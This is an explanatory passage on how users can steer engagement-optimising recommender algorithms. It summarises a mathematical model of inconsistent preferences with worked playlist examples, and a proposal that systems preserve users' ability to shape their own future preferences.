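Some of these problems would matter less if users could limit a system's influence themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine the related question of what it would take for a user to steer an algorithm that optimizes only for engagement.

In the model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. For example, a person may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts listening to the singer, she listens for longer, so the algorithm has an incentive to recommend more of those songs.

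She can change this by refusing to open some of the distracting playlists. Suppose a distracting playlist keeps her listening for 20 minutes on average and a calm one for 8. If she always opens the calm playlists, recommending them works better for the algorithm only when she opens fewer than 40% of the distracting ones, because 40% of 20 minutes is 8 minutes. Each time she refuses, she misses music she would have enjoyed a little.

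Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. In a simplified example, she values a distracting playlist at 1 and a calm one at 3, and the algorithm switches to calm ones after she has refused six distracting ones. Over $n$ recommendations, she gets a total value of $3(n - 6)$ if she refuses and $n$ if she gives in, so refusing is better only if $n$ is more than 9. Shirali proves that such a critical horizon exists in the full model. Users can steer the algorithm if they look beyond that horizon; otherwise it steers them. Other people's tastes can increase the effort required, because the algorithm has to learn that she differs from them.

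A signal that takes a little effort to send can help considerably. Suppose the app adds a button that means "I don't want this", and two clicks are enough to make it switch. If each click lowers her payoff by 1 and she still listens to the two playlists, she gets 0 from those and 3 from each one afterwards. Her total is $3(n - 2)$, which is better than giving in when $n$ is more than 3. A regulator could require such a button without defining preference stability, though it would also have to check that the algorithm responded to it.

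These results are theoretical, and they assume that the algorithm correctly infers how users behave and that a user's interests stay fixed during a session. The model therefore shows how a user can get what she already wants from an algorithm, but not how she can stop it from changing what she wants.

Users have other options, such as setting rules in advance or taking breaks, but neither is a complete defence. Alice later asked her assistant to ignore her rule, and people who turned off X's algorithm still saw posts from the accounts it had led them to follow. Measuring one's own preferences does not help much either, because ordinary drift and noise can hide a large induced change in one person.

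Kanwal and Tran would make the system partly responsible. They propose that when it is unsure what a person wants, it should favour actions that preserve her ability to shape her own future, including what she may come to believe and want. For a reading assistant, this could mean continuing to offer long articles to someone who has stopped choosing them. A company could technically comply by leaving the articles in a menu that nobody opens, so a reviewer would have to check whether people saw them.
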